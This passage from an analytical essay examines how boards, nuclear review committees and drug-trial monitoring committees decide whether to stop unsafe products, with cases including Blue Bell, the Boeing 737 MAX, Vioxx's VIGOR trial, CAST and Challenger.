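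Replacing managers is also a slow way to stop a product. Among Israeli companies with a government stake, the median chief executive lasted a little over three years. A board that waits for enough evidence to dismiss a chief executive may leave an unsafe product on sale for much of that time. The prospect of dismissal could still make managers more careful (an anticipation effect), but only if they expect the directors to find out about the problem.

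### Risk officers and bank losses

If boards do most of their work outside formal votes, it might show up in results. Ellul and Yerramilli (2012), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, tested this on 72 listed American bank holding companies, which held 78% of the banking system's assets at the end of 2007. They gave each bank a score for every year from 1994 to 2009, based on six facts:

- whether it had a chief risk officer;
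- whether that person was an executive officer;
- whether that person was among the five best-paid executives;
- how the risk officer's pay compared with the chief executive's;
- whether any independent member of the board's risk committee had worked in banking or finance;
- whether that committee met more often than average.

The main measure of danger was tail risk, the average fall in a bank's share price on the worst 5% of trading days in a year. It averaged 4.7% across the sample. Banks with higher scores in 2005 and 2006 had lower tail risk, fewer bad loans and better returns during the crisis of 2007 and 2008. From 1995 to 2010, a higher score in one year was also associated with lower tail risk in the next, after allowing for size and other differences.

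Four of the six facts are about the risk officer and two are about the committee, so the study is better evidence for powerful risk officers than for active committees. It doesn't record whether either ever rejected anything. Every bank in the sample had a risk officer by 2008, so simply having one can't have been enough. The officer was among the five best-paid executives at fewer than half of the banks.

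Cautious banks may also choose both low risk and strong controls, in which case the controls needn't have caused the low risk. To examine this possibility, Ellul and Yerramilli looked at what banks did after Russia's financial crisis in 1998. If banks adjust their controls to the dangers they face, those with the worst losses should have strengthened them most. Instead, the banks with high tail risk in 1998 had weaker controls than other banks over the next decade, and their control scores rose by no more than the others' did. This fits the idea that some banks are habitually more cautious than others.

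To deal with the problem, Ellul and Yerramilli compared each bank with itself over time, which removes the effect of any habit that stays the same. The link between stronger controls and lower risk remained. But a newly cautious chief executive might promote the risk officer and cut back risky trading in the same year, and the comparison would then make it look as if the promotion had caused the cut. Further tests suggested that such changes of attitude couldn't explain the whole result. The researchers still thought both explanations mattered in practice and were very hard to separate.

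In 2018 Congress relieved many large banks of some of the rules it had imposed after the financial crisis. Chronopoulos, Wilson and Yilmaz (2022), in *Regulatory Burden and Bank Risk*, followed 91 bank holding companies from 2015 to early 2020 and found that the large banks that benefited took on more risk and became more profitable. This is fairly good evidence that the rules as a whole had held risk down. We can learn little from it about risk committees, because banks with more than $50 billion in assets still had to have one.

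### Blue Bell's ice cream

Blue Bell Creameries made only ice cream, so contamination was about the most serious risk it faced. In early 2015 its products caused a listeria outbreak that killed three people, and a stockholder sued the directors. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), the Delaware Supreme Court had to decide whether the case could go ahead, so it assumed the complaint's allegations were true, and no trial has tested them.

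According to the complaint, tests had repeatedly found listeria at the company's plants in 2013 and 2014, and managers knew. The board had no committee for food safety and no regular time to discuss it. Managers gave the directors some favourable news about safety but not the worrying reports. As far as the minutes show, the directors first discussed listeria in February 2015, after the company had begun a limited recall. They left the response to management.

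In late March the company had to recall more products. The board met two days later and passed a resolution supporting the chief executive and the staff and encouraging them to make wholesome ice cream. On 20 April, about two months after the board first heard of the problem, the company recalled all its products.

Blue Bell's directors had the power to stop sales at any time during those two months, and the minutes don't show them considering it. For the two years before that, managers hadn't told them about the danger, so they could hardly have objected to it. The court didn't accept this as an excuse, because Delaware law requires directors to make a good-faith effort to set up a system for monitoring a company's central risks. It found that the complaint supported an inference that the directors had made no such effort and let the case proceed. The parties later settled for $60 million.

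### Boeing's 737 MAX

Boeing's directors had more warning. A Lion Air 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia on 29 October 2018, killing 189 people, after software that Boeing had added to the plane repeatedly pushed its nose down. A second MAX crashed in Ethiopia on 10 March 2019, killing 157. In *In re Boeing Company Derivative Litigation* (2021), Delaware's Court of Chancery considered what the board did in the four and a half months between the crashes. As with Blue Bell, the court decided only whether a stockholders' suit could continue, relying on the complaint and internal documents.

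Before the first 737 MAX crash, no committee of Boeing's board was responsible for aircraft safety, and the full board didn't discuss it regularly. The directors held a call about the Lion Air crash on 23 November, almost four weeks after it happened, and attendance was optional. In February 2019 they formally considered for the first time whether to investigate the plane's safety themselves. They decided to wait until the official investigations had finished, and the MAX kept flying.

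After the second crash, regulators in other countries began grounding the plane, and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) did so on 13 March. David Calhoun, the board's lead director, later told newspapers that the board had considered grounding the MAX after the first crash, had met within a day of the second to discuss grounding it, and had recommended doing so. The court treated all three statements as false for the purposes of its decision. It allowed the claims against the directors to go ahead, and the parties settled for $237.5 million.

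This looks like a missed chance to stop a product, though the evidence was less complete in November 2018 than it seems now. Boeing and the FAA had told pilots how to respond if the software activated when it shouldn't, and Boeing was working on a fix. A board without engineers might reasonably have hesitated to overrule both. But it could have asked for an independent opinion on whether the plane should fly in the meantime, which would have cost far less than grounding the fleet.

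In 2019 Boeing's board set up a permanent aerospace safety committee to oversee the design, production and delivery of the company's aircraft. Management and the FAA still decide whether a particular plane is fit to fly.

### Boards that did stop something

Court cases are as skewed a sample as the nuclear investigations, because stockholders sue after a disaster. A company whose board talked managers out of a dangerous launch also has no reason to publicise it, since customers would only learn that managers had wanted to sell something unsafe.

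Boeing provides one of the few public examples of a stop that involved a board. In December 2019, after a board meeting, the company announced that it would suspend production of the 737 MAX the following month. A week later the board replaced the chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg. Regulators had already grounded the plane nine months earlier, and Boeing had about 400 finished aircraft it couldn't deliver, so suspending production was largely a way to save money.

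The failed Chinese proposals and the Israeli board that sent back its budget are better evidence that boards sometimes block what managers want, but neither involved a dangerous product. A fair estimate of how often boards stop products would require the minutes of companies chosen before anyone knew how their products would turn out. Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach chose their companies without regard to any product disaster, so their method would work, but someone would have to apply it to many more than 11 companies and record what happened each time a product came up.

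## Independence and overlapping membership

Chinese directors are more likely to dissent once the chair who appointed them has left. Findings like this support the usual advice to fill oversight bodies with independent people. But a person can be independent in one respect and not in another, and the ties that are easiest to check may not matter most.

### What members can depend on

*SPIRIT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guide to writing trial protocols, says the members of an independent data monitoring committee (DMC) should be "completely uninvolved in the running of the trial" and free from unfair influence by anyone who is involved. This definition covers both overlapping membership, where a reviewer also belongs to or answers to the organisation or team under review, and dependence, where the people under review can reward or punish the reviewer.

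Anyone with a membership list and an organisation chart can count overlapping members. Dependence takes more digging, because it can come from any of these:

- who appoints the members;
- who pays them, and how much;
- who can dismiss them or decline to reappoint them;
- what they own, such as shares in the company;
- where their careers lie, including who might hire them or fund their research next.

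Dependence doesn't require overlap. A professor with no part in a trial may own the sponsor's shares and hope for its next research grant. Overlap usually brings dependence, but an engineer who retires next month can sit on a plant's review committee with little to fear from the station manager. That engineer may still be judging work from his or her own department, and sincere people can miss their own mistakes even when their jobs are secure.

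| | Drug trial committee | On-site nuclear board | Off-site nuclear board | Company board |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who appoints members | Sponsor or steering committee | Plant executive | Operator | Shareholders, usually from the board's own list |
| Who pays them | Sponsor | Operator, as their employer | Operator | Company |
| Where their careers lie | Universities and hospitals, often with industry funding | The plant | Mostly the nuclear industry | Often other companies |
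| Overlap with those under review | Usually none | Nearly complete | Partial | The chief executive and sometimes other managers |

In every column, the organisation under review pays the reviewers. Independence in these settings is therefore a matter of degree.

### The argument for independent members

The case for independence runs roughly as follows:

1. Members who depend on the people under review expect to lose something if they object.
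2. This makes them less likely to object when the evidence calls for it.
3. Independent members would see the same evidence and understand it equally well.
4. Their objections would carry the body.
5. So a body of independent members stops more of the unsafe products it reviews.

The conclusion is about the share of unsafe products a body catches, not how often it uses its power to stop a release. That rate could even fall if makers fixed more problems in advance.

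Premise 4 can fail when independent members are a minority, as they typically were on the Chinese boards. The other premises are harder to judge. A trial of the painkiller Vioxx is the best-documented case for judging the first two.

### The Vioxx trial

In 1999 the drug company Merck was running a trial called VIGOR, which compared Vioxx (rofecoxib) with naproxen, an older painkiller, in 8,076 people with rheumatoid arthritis. The trial tested whether Vioxx was easier on the stomach and gut. Serious damage was about half as common with Vioxx, according to *Selective COX-2 Inhibitors*. A five-member safety board was monitoring the other side effects.

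By 1 November, 79 of roughly 4,000 patients on Vioxx had had serious heart problems or died, compared with 41 on naproxen, according to NPR's *Timeline* (2007). The minutes of the board's November meeting call the trends "disconcerting" but add that "the numbers of events are small". The board voted to continue and to meet again in a month. In December the risk on Vioxx was still twice as high, and the board again voted to continue, but it wanted Merck to plan an analysis of the heart problems before the trial ended.

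VIGOR had enough events to suggest a real difference in risk. If the two drugs were equally risky, 120 events would split at least as unevenly as 79 to 41 less than once in 1,000 trials. The equivalent figure for the deaths that ended Pfizer's torcetrapib trial was a little less than once in 100. The board's repeated looks at the data weaken the VIGOR evidence somewhat, but probably not enough to make chance a good explanation for the imbalance.

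The board had a better reason to hesitate, because VIGOR compared Vioxx with naproxen and had no placebo group. In the torcetrapib trial, both groups took atorvastatin, so the new drug was the likely cause of the extra deaths. The VIGOR board later told NPR it could not determine whether Vioxx was harming patients, naproxen was protecting them by making their blood less likely to clot, or both. But if Vioxx was harmless, naproxen must have prevented nearly half of the serious heart problems and deaths. It must also have prevented about four-fifths of the heart attacks, based on the final rates of 0.5% with Vioxx and 0.1% with naproxen in *Can Electronic Health Records Databases Complement Spontaneous Reporting System Databases?*.

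NPR asked several experts about the decision, and the blog post *Allegations of Conflicts of Interest and the Decision to Continue the VIGOR Trial* (2006) quotes NPR's findings at length. One expert, Curt Furberg of Wake Forest University, said there was no good evidence that naproxen protected the heart in this way. In retrospect, he and two others thought the trial should have ended early.

The board's chair was Michael Weinblatt, a rheumatologist in Boston. NPR reported that he and his wife owned $73,000 of Merck stock when he took the post. If stopping the trial had cut Merck's share price by a quarter, they would have lost about $18,000. Soon after the board's last meeting, while some patients were still taking their drugs, he signed a contract to advise Merck for 12 days over two years at $5,000 a day, or $60,000 in all. Another member, David Bjorkman, told NPR that he had not spoken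 for Merck while on the board, but then checked his records and found that he had given talks for its speakers' bureau in the summer of 1999.

Weinblatt confirmed the advisory work in a written reply but denied any conflict, saying the board "had completed its task". He also said he had exercised independent medical judgement throughout. The share figure comes from NPR's reporting. Ellenberg (2012), in *Protecting Clinical Trial Participants and Protecting Data Integrity*, also mentions "nontrivial financial relationships" between Merck and the chair of the committee for an important Vioxx trial.

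The board also had an overlap problem. NPR reported that a Merck employee attended all its meetings, including the private deliberations, and wrote the minutes. Merck's lawyer said her presence did not stifle discussion. Deborah Shapiro, a senior statistician at Merck, supported part of NPR's account in June 2005, when she testified that nobody had known which patients were taking which drug "except me and the data safety monitoring board". The quotation comes from *Deposition Testimony of Deborah Shapiro*, which the law firm Kline & Specter published while representing people suing Merck.

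Shapiro's access to the results caused trouble for Merck later. In late December 1999, the company removed 21 kinds of event, including heart failure, from the list of those that experts would examine as possible blood clots. When the lawyers pressed her on the timing, she testified that nobody had based the change on VIGOR's results, and that the removed events had not been yielding suitable cases. That may well be true, but an outsider has to take her word for it. If a statistician from outside Merck had prepared the board's reports, nobody at the company would have had the results. The FDA recommended such an arrangement in 2006, according to Ellenberg.

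It is difficult to say how much the ties influenced the decision to continue. Honest doubt about naproxen could also explain it, and Weinblatt was one member of five. When Merck wanted to put off the analysis of heart problems, he insisted on it. But he then accepted Merck's proposal to count only the problems reported up to a month before the trial ended, which left three of the 20 heart attacks on Vioxx out of the published results. The advisory contract came after that, so it could have influenced him only if he was expecting it, and NPR's reporting doesn't establish that he was.

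The board should probably have stopped VIGOR. Its uncertainty about naproxen was reasonable, but the figures it had by December 1999 were already a strong reason to stop. Stopping that month would have shortened the trial by only two or three months, but Vioxx was already on sale, and a trial halted because of heart problems would have been harder to explain away than figures published at the end.

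Merck withdrew Vioxx in September 2004, after the board of a later trial recommended stopping that trial, as Nissen (2006) recounts in *ADAPT*. The trial compared Vioxx with a placebo, so the difference between the groups could not be attributed to a benefit from a comparison drug. The two boards had such different evidence that their decisions are a poor test of whether independence matters.

Merck also tested Vioxx in people with Alzheimer's disease or at risk of it, and those trials had no board. Only Merck's own investigators could compare the groups, and they saw no safety problem. Researchers who later reviewed the records judged that a board would have stopped one of the trials early because of the deaths and because more patients on Vioxx progressed to Alzheimer's (Medical Xpress, 2008). They may be right, but they were judging with hindsight, and VIGOR's board had let its trial continue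 despite a doubled risk.

The inquiry into Merck's conduct raised the same question about independence. A committee of Merck's directors commissioned an outside law firm to investigate. According to Merck, the 20-month investigation found that senior managers had acted with integrity. A securities lawyer with no part in the litigation was unimpressed, saying of law firms in that position, "We're not paid to be impartial" (Los Angeles Times, *Merck-Funded Study Backs It on Vioxx Issue*).

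### How members join a trial committee

Sponsors find most committee members themselves. In CTTI's survey, 74% of 72 members said a sponsor had contacted them about joining a committee, and 39% said a committee's chair or members had asked them (respondents could name several routes). Two-thirds of the 49 organisers who answered a similar question looked for people who had served on earlier committees. A member who wants more of this work therefore has some reason to please sponsors, but also to protect a reputation for sound judgement.

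The sponsor usually also checks candidates for conflicts of interest. The committee's chair then reviews the members' declarations, but the sponsor has normally chosen the chair. CTTI found that regulators and ethics committees may comment on a committee's independence but don't assess its members' qualifications.

Personal ties also affect independence. For *Ethical preparedness of data monitoring committees (DMCs) to oversee international clinical trials* (2024), Hinga, Ibrahim and colleagues interviewed 22 DMC members from nine countries. Most had joined through colleagues' recommendations or invitations, often without an application or interview, which gave the impression that the committees were closed clubs. One member cited respect for the colleague who had asked as a reason for accepting, a kind of loyalty that a declaration of financial interests would not reveal.

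Stegert and colleagues found that 30 (12%) of the 257 boards planned in the protocols they examined included a representative of the sponsor. But 119 of the protocols gave no details of who would serve. Among the 138 that gave some details, the share was 22%.

The same figures allow a rough test of whether these representatives discourage stops. Among trials with a known outcome, investigators discontinued four of the 28 with a sponsor's representative (14%), compared with 59 of the other 216 (27%). Critics would predict the lower rate, but chance alone would produce a gap this large about one time in five. Most discontinued trials also end for reasons such as poor recruitment, which have little to do with who sits on the board.

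Government sponsors can also put pressure on committees. The US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute ran the Women's Health Initiative, a large set of trials, and its staff took full part in the monitoring meetings. According to Ellenberg, the institute refused to let the committee deliberate without its staff and at times pressed the committee on what to recommend. According to a 2009 paper on the institute's practice, when the institute was unhappy with a recommendation, it worked with the committee on a revision it would accept. The institute has since allowed committees to meet without its staff.

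If a sponsor helps to rewrite advice it dislikes, the finding that sponsors almost always accept committees' advice may count some overrides as acceptance. The outside experts were also in a weak position to resist, because many depended on the institute's parent agency for research money. Columbia Journalism Review noted a similar claim by a lawyer suing Merck, who told the New York Times that the FDA's outside advisers feared losing lucrative trial work if they said no. He had an obvious interest in saying so, and the DMC members CTTI surveyed said they had never suffered for a decision.

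Some critics want an independent public body to choose committee members. Ellenberg doubts that a single organisation could find suitable experts for every commercial trial, and suggests that the FDA or a central ethics committee could instead reject candidates who are too close to the sponsor. The sponsor would still find people with the right knowledge but would no longer have the final say. Reviewing candidates would also take a good deal of the regulator's time.

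### Managers who review their own plant

On-site nuclear boards are designed to have far more overlapping membership than trial committees. A proposed change to a plant can affect its operators, maintenance crews and radiation protection staff, and the managers of those departments know best what might go wrong. They are also available when the plant needs an answer the same day.

Members of these boards overlap less with the people behind any single proposal than with the plant's management as a whole. When engineering proposes a change, the operations manager did not write it and may have to deal with the results. But the operations and engineering managers share a boss and an interest in keeping the plant running, and the engineering manager may be reviewing a proposal from operations the next week, so each has a reason to go easy on the other. At McGuire the station manager was also a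 member, so anyone who objected might have been contradicting the boss in person.

Outside members took no part in the plant's earlier decisions, and they can compare the plant with others. At Davis-Besse, for example, a member from a plant that had already cut larger inspection openings might have asked why Davis-Besse hadn't. Outside members can also take a concern to senior executives without going through the station manager.

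The NRC's old model text for plant licences allowed only a minority of an off-site board's quorum to have direct responsibility for operating the plant. This limited overlap but did little to ensure independence, because a head-office executive could count as having no direct responsibility even if their bonus depended on the plant's output. Outside members are limited too, because they visit a few times a year, rely on what the staff show them, and mostly come from the same industry, where they may hope for further work.

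### Directors with ties to the chief executive

Researchers have studied personal ties more thoroughly in company boardrooms than in trials or power plants. The usual test of a director's independence looks for financial and family ties. *It Pays to Have Friends* (Hwang and Kim, 2009) also counted social ties to the chief executive, such as a shared university, military service or home region. Among large American companies, 87% of boards were independent by the usual test, but only 62% were when social ties counted. Boards that passed both tests paid their chief executives less and were more likely to dismiss them after poor results.

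When directors were appointed also seems to matter. Coles, Daniel and Naveen (2014), in *Co-opted Boards*, measured the share of directors who had joined after the current chief executive took office. As that share rose, whether the chief executive kept the job depended less on performance, and the chief executive's pay rose. Formally independent directors who had joined under the current chief executive behaved much like directors who were not independent.

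Chief executives can also influence board appointments by sitting on the nominating committee. *CEO Involvement in the Selection of New Board Members* (Shivdasani and Yermack, 1999) found that companies appointed fewer independent directors and more directors with conflicts of interest when the chief executive sat on the nominating committee or no such committee existed.

These studies support the premise that ties make people less willing to object, but they measure that willingness through pay and dismissals. A director who is lenient about a friend's salary might still refuse to let that friend sell a dangerous product.

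### What managers tell a friendly board

The best counterargument is that independent members might not see the same evidence. Adams and Ferreira (2007), in *A Theory of Friendly Boards*, start from the fact that directors both advise and monitor the chief executive. A chief executive who shares information gets better advice but also makes it easier for the board to interfere, which an independent board is more inclined to do. The chief executive may therefore tell an independent board less, and shareholders can be better off with a friendlier board that is told more.

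Suppose managers know of ten unsafe products. They tell a friendly board about eight, and it stops four of them. They tell a strict board about only three, and it stops all three. The strict board is the better judge of what it sees, but it prevents less harm. If it could discover four of the other seven products itself, it would stop seven in total, three more than the friendly board.

The argument depends on managers controlling what the reviewers learn. Corporate directors get nearly all their information from managers, so it applies fully to them. A DMC, by contrast, gets its results from a statistical centre, so it sees the same deaths whether it is strict or friendly. The argument also assumes that managers want the board's advice. A committee that only approves or refuses offers them little, so they may tell it as little as possible even if it is friendly.

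Insiders may also understand more of what they see. *We all want to succeed, but we've also got to be realistic* (Daykin, Selman and colleagues, 2017) reports observations of the committees that run and steer eight British trials. In one trial, the lead investigator asked the management group to approve extra tissue samples, a request he considered straightforward. A senior member of the team that ran the trial day to day pointed out that this would probably mean amending the protocol, and asked whether the hospitals could cope. An outside expert could easily have missed both points.

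Sponsors also have to weigh expertise against independence when they choose members, because the people who know a treatment best have usually worked on it, often with some company's money. David DeMets, a statistician who had served on monitoring boards for 30 years, told NPR's *Q&A* (2006) that a demand for "absolute separation" might lower the level of expertise. These objections mostly don't apply to a ban on owning shares in the sponsor, since selling his Merck stock would not have reduced Weinblatt's knowledge of arthritis.

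### Separating independence from good management

As with the banks' risk controls, even a strong link between independent reviewers and good results might only mean that careful organisations choose independent reviewers and also make safer products. Their reviewers would then have less to stop, so independence could be associated with fewer stops as well as fewer accidents. Companies also often add outsiders after a disaster, as Boeing did when it set up its safety committee, which can bias the comparison against independent reviewers.

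Comparing members of the same body avoids much of this problem. For example, in the Chinese study, second-term directors dissented more than first-term colleagues at the same company on the same proposal. But experience could explain part of the difference.

Fracassi and Tate (2012), in *External Networking and Internal Firm Governance*, used the deaths and retirements of directors to study directors' ties to the chief executive, because these departures can remove a tie without any decision to make the board stricter. They found that such ties reduced companies' value, particularly where other checks on management were weak.

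*When Are Outside Directors Effective?* (Duchin, Matsusaka and Ozbas, 2010) studied companies that American rules forced to add outside directors. Performance improved where the outsiders could easily learn about the company and worsened where they could not. This is fairly direct support for the view that independence helps only if the independent people can find out what is going on.

The strongest evidence comes from a field experiment with pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories normally chose and paid their own auditors. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013), a randomly selected group of factories instead got randomly assigned auditors, who were paid fixed fees from a central fund and had some of their readings rechecked. These auditors were much less likely to pass factories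 that broke the limits, and the factories then cut their pollution. Good management can't explain the difference, because the factories were selected at random. But the experiment changed how auditors were appointed, paid and checked all at once, so it doesn't show which change mattered most. Auditors also only report on a factory and have no power to close it.

No comparable experiment seems to exist for bodies that hold a release veto. If nuclear operators drop their off-site boards at different times, researchers could run a partial one by comparing plants before and after, but the boards' records would have to become public. A cheaper experiment could use data from old drug trials. Researchers could give several panels of experts the same interim results, tell randomly chosen panels that the sponsor had hired them and might do so again, and see which panels recommended stopping. The VIGOR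 figures from November 1999 would be an obvious choice, although the researchers would have to disguise the drug.

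## Access to information

A body that never hears of a danger can't object to it, however independent its members are. But "access to information" can mean any of four things:

- The right to see data. A charter may entitle a body to every record, or only to what managers choose to show it.
- Receiving data in time, while a stop can still prevent harm and before the figures are badly out of date.
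- Receiving it from someone other than the product's makers, who may leave out the bad parts or explain them away.
- Being able to interpret it. This takes expertise, but also something to compare the figures with.

An oversight body can be poorly informed even if it has the right to demand records or has been told about a problem. Boeing's directors could have demanded any record about the 737 MAX but relied on what managers told them. The board at Davis-Besse heard about the clogging filters but was given a wrong explanation for it.

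### The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial

People who have frequent extra heartbeats after a heart attack are about four times as likely to die as those who don't. In the 1980s doctors began giving these patients encainide and flecainide, two drugs that suppress the extra beats. Most assumed that fewer extra beats would mean fewer deaths, although no trial had shown it. In 1987 the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute began the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST), which tested the assumption with these two drugs and a third, moricizine.

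DeMets and Friedman, in *The Data Monitoring Experience in the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial*, describe what the trial's monitoring board saw and when. Investigators first tried the drugs on each patient. Patients whose extra heartbeats fell by at least 80% entered the main trial, where they were randomly assigned either the drug that had worked for them or a placebo. In January 1988, before any results had come in, the board chose to view them under coded labels, so members could compare the two groups without knowing which was on the drugs. The board kept the right to lift the codes at any time.

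The board saw its first results in September 1988. Three of the 576 patients in one group had died suddenly, and 19 of the 571 in the other. If the drugs made no difference, a split that uneven would occur less than once in 1,000 trials. The board did not break the codes that hid which group was taking the drugs, made no recommendation and planned to meet again in six months. Its reasons were that 22 deaths were only about 5% of the number expected by the end, and that the trial was about long-term use. Members who shared the general faith in the drugs would probably also have guessed that the 19 deaths were in the placebo group.

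The trial's coordinating centre, which was separate from the board, raised the alarm. It compiled the data and reviewed the figures every month, and in late January 1989 it told the institute that the difference between the groups had grown. On 13 February the institute saw the results by actual treatment. The board learned on a conference call 17 days later that more patients were dying on the drugs. The board asked the centre to check that nobody had mixed up the treatment codes, and to ask every hospital for deaths it had not yet reported.

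When the board met on 16 and 17 April, 33 patients on encainide or flecainide had died suddenly, compared with nine on placebo, and 56 had died from any cause, compared with 22. The board recommended dropping both drugs and told the institute the same day. Both were already on the market, and their manufacturers estimated that more than 200,000 Americans were taking them (Maloney, 1989, *Consequences of the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial*).

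Fleming, Ellenberg and DeMets (2018) write in *Data Monitoring Committees* that coding may have delayed the stop, but it probably does not explain the whole seven months between the two meetings. In their short account, the board saw unblinded data only once the deaths had reached 33 against nine. In the fuller account, the board had lifted the codes about six weeks earlier.

The September figures were also misleading because hospitals had yet to report ten sudden deaths, seven of them on placebo. The true count was 22 on the drugs and ten on placebo, a split that chance alone would produce about one time in 20. If the board had recommended stopping in September, its evidence would have weakened as the missing reports arrived. DeMets, who co-wrote both accounts, and Friedman thought this would have put the board in a very awkward position.

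The codes probably delayed the end of the trial by less than seven months. A board that knew the 19 patients who died had been on the drugs would presumably have asked for the missing reports at once and met again within weeks, and might have ended the trial a few months sooner. According to the corrected figures, at least 11 more patients on the drugs died suddenly between the two meetings, though some of them would have died anyway.

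The board behaved differently when the trial continued with moricizine alone. In April 1991 it again saw coded results, which showed 12 sudden deaths in one group and three in the other during the first two weeks of treatment. It lifted the codes at that meeting and found that all 12 patients had been taking moricizine. It let the trial run for three more months, then recommended ending it when the count was 15 to three.

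### Why statisticians turned against coded results

Coding the treatment groups is meant to keep a committee objective, because members who don't know which group is on the drug can't favour it, even unconsciously. Fleming's course slides, *Data Monitoring Committees* (2018), list two further reasons raised when one committee debated the question, that members might leak the results or overreact to a difference that wasn't real.

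Meinert (1998), in *Masked Monitoring in Clinical Trials*, argues that coding the treatment groups, so that the committee doesn't know which one received the drug, makes the committee more objective but less competent. Coding makes sense only if the right decision is the same whichever group is doing worse, and usually it isn't. A committee needs less evidence to stop a trial because the drug does harm than because it works. In CAST, one group had 19 deaths and the other had three, which would have been a reason to wait if the drug was saving lives but to act quickly if it was killing people. Committees also investigate a surprising difference before they act on it, and under coding they have to do so twice, once assuming the drug helps and once assuming it harms.

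Meinert says that members hesitate to use their right to lift the codes, because asking suggests that they are about to recommend a change, and that the argument over whether to ask can last several meetings. The CAST board had this right in September 1988 and didn't use it.

Keeping the treatment code secret can also do harm, because a safety board has to compare a drug's side effects with its benefits. The monitoring board for one trial of Aldactone, a heart failure drug, disagreed about whether to use codes. Aldactone is known to raise potassium levels and enlarge men's breasts, so a table of side effects would have revealed which group was taking it. As a compromise, the board's reports labelled the groups A and B for most results but X and Y for those two side effects, according to *Stopping the Randomized Aldactone Evaluation Study Early for Efficacy*. A member who saw more cases of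 high potassium in group X could not tell from the labels whether X was also the group with fewer deaths.

Fleming, Ellenberg and DeMets reject coding for similar reasons. It slows the recognition of harm, and in many trials the side effects reveal the code anyway. A committee that oversaw government AIDS trials gave up coding in 1988, after two years. A sponsor still has to keep coded results from its own staff, because the FDA treats figures split into groups A and B as unblinded whether or not anyone can identify the groups.

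Members who know which treatment each group received can also catch mistakes in the report. Fleming and colleagues mention two trials, one in acute care and one in cancer, in which the report's treatment codes were reversed, so each group's results appeared under the other's name. Both committees noticed because the patterns of side effects, benefits and patients stopping treatment didn't fit what they knew of the drug. Aldactone, for instance, can cause breast enlargement in men, so if a report had shown this mainly in the placebo group, its readers would have suspected an error. An undetected reversal could lead a committee to stop a trial for harm when the drug was saving lives.

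Nobody seems to have tested coding by giving some committees coded results and others plain ones. The case against coding is mostly an argument about how people make decisions, which CAST illustrates fairly well.

### The independent statistician

Whoever prepares the committee's report sees the results. Traditionally this was the trial's own statistician, who also advised the sponsor on the design. In Ellenberg's example of the trouble this can cause, a trial is measuring whether a drug relieves heart failure when another trial finds that a similar drug prolongs life. The sponsor may then want to make survival the main measure instead. If the statistician helping with that decision already knows how many patients have died in each group, nobody can be sure that the knowledge didn't influence the choice.

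Most commercial trials now use two statisticians. One works with the sponsor and doesn't see the comparison between groups. The other works outside the sponsor and prepares the committee's report. *Data monitoring committees* (Fleming, DeMets and colleagues, 2017), a paper that grew out of an expert panel, says the second statistician should have all the trial's data, not just enough to fill in the planned tables. The committee can then ask for a new analysis without the sponsor's permission or knowledge. The panel also wanted the statistician's budget to include money for such requests.

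The committee should see data on benefits as well as harms. Some sponsors have tried to restrict committees to safety data, which can mislead the committees. Drugs that prevent blood clots, for instance, tend to cause bleeding. A committee that sees only the bleeding might stop a trial in which the drug was preventing more heart attacks than it caused bleeds, or might accept a serious harm because it assumes some benefit must justify it.

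This arrangement handles the source of the information well, but other aspects of access less well. An outside statistician may know the trial less well than the statistician who helped design it, and may miss things or explain them badly. Some outside statisticians work for an organisation that is also paid to manage the trial's data and would lose work if the trial ended early. Reports can run to thousands of pages of tables. In a survey that the panel cites, only 8% of committee members had received any training for the job.

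The data are also always somewhat old. According to Fleming's slides, the cut-off for new data usually falls six to nine weeks before the committee meets. In a 1989 trial of the HIV drug zidovudine (AZT), the gap was 12 weeks. The committee saw that the disease had progressed in eight patients on the lower dose and 31 on placebo. An update two weeks later added nine cases on the drug and seven on placebo. The result still met the trial's standard for stopping, but by a much smaller margin. The missing reports had made AZT look more effective than it was, whereas in CAST they had made a drug look more harmful.

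A trial of a diet drug combining naltrexone and bupropion shows why committees guard early results closely. When the trial had recorded about a quarter of the heart attacks, strokes and deaths from heart disease it was designed to count, there were 35 on the drug and 59 on placebo. Fleming and colleagues report that more than 100 people, including the company's directors, had access to these figures, although the agreed plan restricted them to a small team. In the next part of the trial, there were 55 on the drug and 43 on placebo. The committee, which had seen both sets of figures, recommended continuing the trial. That same day, the company published only the first set, to support a patent claim that the drug protected the heart. As a result, the trial ended early without settling whether the drug was safe.

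### The launch of Challenger

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of the booster rockets that rubber O-rings should have sealed. President Reagan appointed a commission, chaired by the former secretary of state William Rogers, to investigate. Its report that June describes a formal approval process that, on paper, worked as designed. Contractors certified their parts to NASA's project managers, who certified them to the managers of the shuttle programme, who reported to headquarters, and every level had to agree before each flight.

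The evening before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, learned that the temperature would fall far below freezing overnight. Cold makes rubber stiff and slow to seal. On a conference call with NASA, Thiokol recommended against launching below 53°F, the temperature of the joints on the coldest earlier flight. NASA's booster managers at the Marshall Space Flight Center disputed the reasoning. Thiokol's staff left the call to talk among themselves, and a senior executive told the vice president for engineering to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Thiokol's managers then decided without the engineers, and the company returned to the call and recommended launching.

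The Marshall managers considered the matter settled at their level. They didn't mention it to Arnold Aldrich, who managed the shuttle programme, or to Jesse Moore, the headquarters official who made the final decision. The commission found that those who decided to launch didn't know about Thiokol's first recommendation or its engineers' continued opposition. It thought they would very probably have waited if they had known all the facts.

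Moore and Aldrich could have asked for any information, but everything they learned about the boosters came through managers who had already decided in favour of launching. The people on the call had the information but misread it. They concentrated on the flights with damaged O-rings, one of which had taken off on a warm day, so the link with cold looked weak. The commission also included the flights without damage. It found that O-rings had suffered heat damage on three of the 20 flights at 66°F or above and on all four of the colder ones. If temperature made no difference, the four coldest flights would all be among the seven damaged ones only about once in 300 times. Choosing the dividing line after the accident makes the pattern look a little stronger than it is, but anyone at Thiokol or Marshall could have made the same comparison that evening.

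A warning might not have stopped the launch. On the morning of the launch, Rockwell, which built the orbiter, told Moore and Aldrich that it could not assure them the ice on the launch pad was safe. They went ahead, although the commission agreed with Aldrich that Rockwell had not clearly said no. Headquarters had also received a briefing on O-ring damage in August 1985. The commission thought the briefing was detailed enough to require a repair before the next flight, but the shuttle kept flying.

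### Whether information matters more than independence

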